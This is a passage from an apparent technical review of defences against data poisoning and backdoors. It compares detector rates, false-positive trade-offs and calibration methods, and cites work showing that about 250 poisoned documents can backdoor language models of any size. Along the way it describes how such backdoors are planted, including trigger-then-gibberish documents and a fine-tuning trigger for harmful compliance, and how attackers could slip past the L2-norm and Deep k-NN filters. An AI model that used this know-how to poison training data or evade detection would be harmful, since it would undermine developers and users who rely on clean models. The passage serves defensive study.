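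Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, also used a trusted dataset, but to judge whole models instead of training samples. They fitted a one-class SVM to the data's activations in a clean model, then ran held-out trusted data through each client's model and measured the share of the resulting activations that the SVM rejected. If the share was too high, the server discarded the client's update. They report better results than existing defences on heart-signal and activity-recognition data. Judging a whole model is easier for an SVM than finding individual poisoned samples, because the SVM can misjudge many samples and still show that the model is abnormal.

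Several recent tests of one-class SVMs also come from outside poisoned-sample detection, and the researchers often had information that a defender against poison lacks. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the SVM identified malicious clients with 97% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for local outlier factor. The input was only each client's loss and classification scores, and the researchers knew which clients were malicious when they built the detectors. In *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026), a study of building-control networks, the SVM had the best average F1 of the detectors tested (0.864) and a recall of 0.958. The researchers chose the detectors' settings by F1 on validation data, which requires labelled attacks.

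The choice of features can matter as much as the method. *NetVAD* (2026) fitted a one-class SVM to a subset of 25,000 records of normal network traffic because the full set would have taken too long. Replacing raw traffic statistics with features from a large pre-trained model raised the SVM's F1 from 45.8% to 61.2% on one dataset and from 0.18% to 33.9% on another. Isolation forest did substantially better on the same task.

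If no clean data are available, the defender can try to clean the training set before fitting the SVM. Zhang and colleagues did this with DBSCAN, a clustering method. It counts a point as part of a dense region if the point has enough neighbours within a fixed distance, and discards points that are neither in such a region nor on the edge of one. They required 100 neighbours. Each type of attack in their public dataset supplied at most 125 records, so malicious records had little chance of forming a dense region of their own. For one type of attack, cleaning brought the SVM's accuracy back to 84%, compared with 85% before the poisoning. Reducing the data to ten dimensions before clustering did not clearly improve the results. With principal component analysis, accuracy ranged from 80% to 89%.

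Cleaning of this kind works only if the poison is sparse. *CatBack* (2025), which describes a backdoor attack on tabular data, reports that DBSCAN never reached an F1 above 0.02 against the attack and that isolation forest caught no poisoned samples. Where DBSCAN does work, a defender who only wants to clean a training set could stop after the clustering, because it has already found the poison. Zhang and colleagues still needed the SVM to detect intrusions on a running system.

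## Detection rate against false positives in poisoning defences

The rarer the poison, the more a detector's false-positive rate matters. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 250 of 10 million training documents, and a detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches about 248 of the poisoned documents but also flags about 100,000 clean ones, so its precision is 0.25%. Checking every flagged document by hand, at a minute each, would take about 1,670 hours.

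For a poison rate $\varepsilon$, a detection rate $R$ and a false-positive rate $F$,

$$\frac{\text{poisoned samples flagged}}{\text{clean samples flagged}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{R}{F}$$

In the example, the first factor is about 1/40,000 and the second is 99. Raising the detection rate to 100% would leave the precision at 0.25%. For a precision of 50%, the product of the two factors must be 1, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0025%, or one clean document in 40,000.

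Only a very large test can show that a detector's false-positive rate is this low. GraCeFul, the clustering filter for fine-tuning data, flagged none of the 3,061 clean samples in one WebQA test. But a detector with an actual false-positive rate of 0.1%, 40 times the rate needed here, would also flag none of them about 5% of the time.

A defender could also combine detectors. If a second detector had the same rates and made errors independently of the first, the documents flagged by both would include about 245 poisoned and 1,000 clean ones, a precision of 20%. A third such detector would raise the precision to 96%. In practice, all three may well flag the same strange but harmless documents, so the gain would probably be smaller.

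### A near-constant number of poisons

The example's poison rate is realistic for language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

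The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and they considered an increase of 50 enough to show that the attack worked.

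The increase exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Ten million documents of 1,200 tokens each would contain 12 billion tokens, about as many as the smallest model was trained on. At that document length, the largest model's training set would have about 217 million documents. The detector in the example would flag about 2.2 million clean documents, and its precision would drop to about 0.01%.

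Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, from its halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples in training. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 made little difference.

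All these backdoors are simple, and a more complicated behaviour might need more poison. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. An ordinary text-quality filter might easily remove documents full of random tokens, but it would not work against poison that reads normally.

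A very low poison rate also weakens the signal for detectors that look for a shared direction. In Chan and Ong's model of input gradients, a trigger $\mu$ at poison rate $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon\|\mu\|^2$ to the variance along its direction. With one poison in 40,000 samples, $\|\mu\|$ would have to be 200 times the standard deviation of the noise to double that variance.

### Removing a fixed share

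Most detectors give each sample a score, and the defender has to choose a threshold. The simplest rule is to remove a fixed share of the samples, starting with the most suspicious. The L2-norm filter does this within each class, and outlier gradient analysis does it across the whole dataset. The rule removes the same share of samples from an unpoisoned dataset, where every removal is a false positive.

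In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) measured how much clean data is lost this way. They poisoned a fine-tuning set of 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 per class, with their attack, which surrounds the target image in feature space. They then tested the two filters that had done best in Peri and colleagues' tests, the L2-norm filter and Deep k-NN. The table shows how many images each filter had to remove to stop the attack almost completely, averaged over 50 target images and eight models. The false-positive rates and precision are calculated from these counts.

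| Poisons | Filter | Images removed | Poisons removed | False-positive rate | Precision | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | L2 norm | 50 | 4.96 | 9.1% | 10% | 42.5% | 0.25% |
| 5 | Deep k-NN | 26 | 4.97 | 4.3% | 19% | 42.5% | 0% |
| 10 | L2 norm | 100 | 9.93 | 18.4% | 10% | 57.75% | 0.25% |
| 10 | Deep k-NN | 31 | 9.91 | 4.3% | 32% | 57.75% | 0.25% |

Aghakhani and colleagues report that with ten poisons, the L2-norm filter discarded 90 images rather than 100, but the attack still succeeded 3% of the time at that setting.

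As in Peri and colleagues' polytope test, the L2-norm filter ranked the poisons almost perfectly, and its threshold caused nearly all the false positives. With five poisons, the filter removed 50 images, 45 of them from the nine classes that contained no poison. A defender who knew the target class could have stopped the attack by removing five images instead of 50.

Deep k-NN does not remove a preset number of images. When the number of poisons doubled, it removed about five more images, its false-positive rate stayed the same and its precision rose. It would presumably remove about 4% of a similar dataset even if none of it were poisoned. But the defender still has to choose the number of neighbours without knowing the number of poisons.

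Deep k-NN also did much worse when the target belonged to none of the training classes. Aghakhani and colleagues tested it against an attack meant to make the model classify pictures of flowers as ships. With 50 neighbours, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it completely required more than 150 neighbours, and the filter then removed over 70 images, about 45 of them clean.

### Looking for a gap in the scores

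A defender who doesn't know the poison rate can look for a gap between low and high scores, as GradSentry does. Activation clustering and GraCeFul similarly split the data into two groups.

An unpoisoned dataset may have no real gap at which to split the data. GraCeFul splits it anyway and can discard a large share of the samples. GradSentry falls back on a fixed threshold, which usually discards far fewer.

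A gap is also hard to find when poison is very rare. If the scores of 10 million clean documents followed a bell curve, about 320 of them would be more than four standard deviations above the average. Adding 250 poisoned documents with scores in that range would hardly change the shape of the curve.

### Calibrating on clean data

With some trusted samples, a defender can set the threshold by measuring how often clean data would exceed it. The detector presented in *RPP* does this for backdoored images. RPP stands for randomized probability perturbation, and the detector relies on the fact that triggers tend to keep working when someone adds random noise to the image. It has four steps:

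1. Train a preliminary model on the suspect data.
2. Add random noise to each suspect image three times. Each time, record the largest change in the probability of any class, and average the three results to get the image's score.
3. Score 100 trusted clean images in the same way.
4. Flag every suspect image that scores no higher than the sixth-lowest trusted image.

The last step is a form of conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds with a known error rate. If a clean suspect image comes from the same distribution as the 100 trusted ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 101st among them. RPP flags the image if it ranks among the lowest six, so the expected false-positive rate is 6/101, or 5.9%. With $n$ trusted images and a chosen error rate $\alpha$, the rate is at most $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$.

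This guarantee doesn't depend on how much poison there is. RPP should remove about 6% of the images from an unpoisoned dataset, but it can flag far more in a heavily poisoned one because the number it flags isn't fixed in advance.

The measured false positive rates were often much higher than $\alpha$. Against the BadNets attack with $\alpha = 0.05$, they ranged from 5.9% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.0% to 31.2% on part of Tiny ImageNet. The rate should vary with the choice of trusted images, but with 100 of them the standard deviation is only about 2.3 percentage points. More likely, the trusted images differed from the clean suspect ones in some way that affected their scores. For example, the preliminary model had trained on the suspect images but not on the trusted ones, so its predictions for the suspect images may have been more stable.

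A very low false-positive rate also requires a lot of trusted data for calibration. The strictest threshold that $n$ trusted samples can support is their lowest score, which gives an expected false-positive rate of $1/(n+1)$. This is about 1% with 100 samples, and a rate of 0.0025% would take about 40,000.

*RPP* also claims a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the detector will catch any poisoned image whose trigger is large enough. The printed proof doesn't establish this. It assumes that the image's score is below the threshold and derives a minimum trigger size, which shows that RPP must miss smaller triggers but not that it will catch larger ones. The measured detection rates are therefore better evidence than the certificate.

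### Reported rates

Spectral signatures, which Brandon Tran and colleagues introduced in 2018, scores samples as SEVER does but uses the activations of one class at a time. It then takes out the highest-scoring samples, removing 1.5 times the expected number of poisons. If the defender expects 100 poisons, the method removes 150 samples. Its precision cannot exceed 67% if that estimate is right, and if the dataset is unpoisoned, all 150 removed samples are clean.

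| Detector | Tested by | Data and attack | Poison rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | *RPP* | CIFAR-10, BadNets | Enough for over 90% attack success | 93.1% | 5.6% |
| Activation clustering | *RPP* | CIFAR-10, BadNets | Same | 97.8% | 2.8% |
| RPP | *RPP* | CIFAR-10, BadNets | Same | 98.5% | 5.9% |
| Spectral signatures | Yuan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, average of 12 attacks | 5% or 10% | 10.7% | 2.6% |
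| Activation clustering | Yuan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, average of 12 attacks | 5% or 10% | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| AGPD (activation gradients) | Yuan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, average of 12 attacks | 5% or 10% | 96.7% | 0.2% |
| Input gradients | Chan and Ong | CIFAR-10, overlay trigger | 1% | 93.0% | 0.8% of the target class |
| GradSentry (parameter gradients) | *GradSentry* | WebQA, BadNets for text | 10% | 100% | 9% |
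| One-class SVM | Peri and colleagues | CIFAR-10, feature collision | About 0.1% | 21% | 1.0% |
| Deep k-NN | Aghakhani and colleagues | 500 CIFAR-10 images, Bullseye Polytope | 1% | 99% | 4.3% |

Only rows from the same source can safely be compared. The first three rows share an attack and a dataset, and so do the next three, although RPP and AGPD had trusted images that the other detectors in those rows didn't use. The last four rows come from four different experiments and can't be ranked against each other or against the rows above. Chan and Ong's false-positive rate also has a different denominator. As a share of all clean images, it would be about 0.08% if their method flagged none outside the target class.

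Activation clustering's detection rate fell from 97.8% in one set of tests to 6.6% in another on the same dataset, probably in large part because poison made up about half of the target class in the second set. The rate for spectral signatures fell almost as far. Each figure measures how a detector did against a particular mix of attacks, so neither set of figures is more correct than the other.

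### Class imbalance

Most tests use datasets in which every class has the same number of images. *RPP* reports results for datasets in which one class is much larger than the other nine. The attacker takes images from the small classes, adds the trigger and labels them as the large class. A model trained on such data already favours the large class, which makes the attack easier. In the most extreme case on MNIST, poisoning 0.3% of the data was enough for a success rate above 95%.

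The next table gives detection rates and false-positive rates for BadNets on CIFAR-10. The imbalance ratio is the size of the large class divided by the size of each small class.

| Imbalance ratio | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1% / 5.6% | 97.8% / 2.8% | 98.5% / 5.9% |
| 10 | 35.2% / 7.3% | 50.8% / 3.8% | 96.7% / 3.2% |
| 100 | 29.7% / 5.3% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 100% / 9.2% |
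| 200 | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 83.3% / 14.3% |

According to *RPP*, the older methods fail because they rely on statistics of whole classes, which become unreliable when a class is very small or dominates the data. RPP judges each image separately. Some of the decline may also come from the small number of poisons. At a ratio of 200, the nine small classes have 225 images in total, so the attacker can't take more than that.

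BadNets was one of the easier attacks for RPP to detect. Across ten attacks, RPP's detection rate was 89–99% on balanced data but 42–83% at an imbalance ratio of 200, where its false-positive rate was 4–23%. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, it caught 75–87% of the poisoned images in six attacks and wrongly flagged 11–24% of the clean ones.

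RPP also depends on a preliminary model that has learned the backdoor. On balanced CIFAR-10 data, RPP's detection rate rose from 88.1% after 20 epochs to 98.5% after 100. Detectors based on the length of the gradient get worse with more training, because their signal fades as the model memorises the poison.

### When leftover poison still works

A filter doesn't always have to catch every poisoned sample to stop an attack. In tests by Souly and colleagues, the gibberish attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 would leave 100, which suggests that even a mediocre detector could have stopped that attack.

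The attacker can respond by adding more poison. If the detector catches a fraction $R$ of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to insert $250/(1-R)$ to leave 250 after filtering. That is 625 if the detector catches 60% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. A high detection rate is therefore worth having even when a lower one would stop the original attack, because it forces the attacker to insert many more documents. This assumes that the extra documents are no easier to detect, but 25,000 similar documents might well be easier to detect.

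In small datasets, a few leftover poisons can do a lot of damage. When Aghakhani and colleagues used ten poisons and the L2-norm filter removed five, the attack's success rate fell only from 57.75% to 37.5%. With 25 poisons, removing 40% of the dataset reduced the success rate from 75% to 70%. They explain that the remaining poisons had more influence because the filter had removed so many clean images. By contrast, the 39 poisoned samples that GraCeFul missed in one WebQA test didn't preserve the backdoor at all. How many poisons a defender can safely leave seems to depend on the attack and on how the model trains, so it is hard to know in advance.

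### When removing clean data does harm

Despite its precision of 0.25%, the detector in the opening example discards only 1% of the clean documents. If those documents are a random sample, the model would probably be about as good without them. Low precision is a more serious problem for a defender who wants to check the flagged documents by hand or trace who supplied them.

At a precision of 0.25%, a detector flags about 400 clean documents for every poisoned one. Removing all the flagged documents is worthwhile on average if keeping a poisoned document is more than 400 times as harmful as losing a clean one, which seems quite plausible for a backdoor in a widely used model. But this calculation treats every poisoned document as equally harmful, while the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the harm is small up to some number of poisoned documents and then rises steeply.

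Filters that discard more data can noticeably lower accuracy. EPIC, which drops samples with isolated gradients, reduced accuracy by four to six percentage points in models trained from scratch. The L2-norm filter in the *Bullseye Polytope* tests had to remove a fifth of the data to stop ten poisons.

A low average false-positive rate can also mean heavy losses for small groups. False positives are rarely random, because many detectors look for unusual samples, and samples from a rare group are unusual by definition. If a language made up 0.5% of the 10 million documents, a filter could delete every document in it and still have a false-positive rate below 1%. In CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the large class has 5,000 images and the nine small ones have 450 in total. A 5% false-positive rate would remove about 270 images, which could be 60% of the images in the small classes.

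Calibrating on clean data guarantees a false-positive rate only on average over all clean samples, so the rate can still be higher for some groups. *RPP* warns that unrepresentative calibration data could cause more false positives in some classes than in others, especially for underrepresented groups. A defender could calibrate a separate threshold for each group, but this requires knowing the groups and having enough trusted samples from each. With only 20 trusted samples in a group, the lowest false-positive rate the method can guarantee is about 5%.

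### Inconsistent testing

The review of 183 papers by Abad and colleagues suggests that defences are hard to compare throughout the field, as they are in the table. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers used about three datasets and between one and five attacks, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021. Few papers reported how long the defence took to run, and most did not discuss its effect on a model with no backdoor.

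Abad and colleagues also ran about 2,800 successful experiments of their own with several published defences. Spectral signatures often preserved the model's accuracy but left the backdoor working. META-SIFT, Zeng and colleagues' method for selecting a clean subset of the data, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. It reduced attack success to 1% or less while accuracy stayed between about 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, it stopped the clean-label attack Narcissus only by reducing accuracy to below 10%.

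By the review's own count, about 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows about the defence (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences), although its introduction claims that researchers almost never test defences against such attackers. These tests matter because Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang found that attackers who know how a defence filters the data can get past it. Aghakhani and colleagues point out simple ways to try this against both of their filters. An attacker could add extra poisons near the existing ones to win the vote in Deep k-NN, or use them to pull the class average towards the poison and evade the L2-norm filter.

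Few tests use poison rates close to those Souly and colleagues studied. Abad and colleagues chose 0.5% as their example of a subtle attack, and only about 5% of the papers they reviewed used that rate. Even 0.5% is 200 times the rate in the example of 250 poisoned documents among 10 million. At 0.5%, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 33%. That might look acceptable in a paper, but readers would have little warning of how the same detector would perform on a language model's training data.
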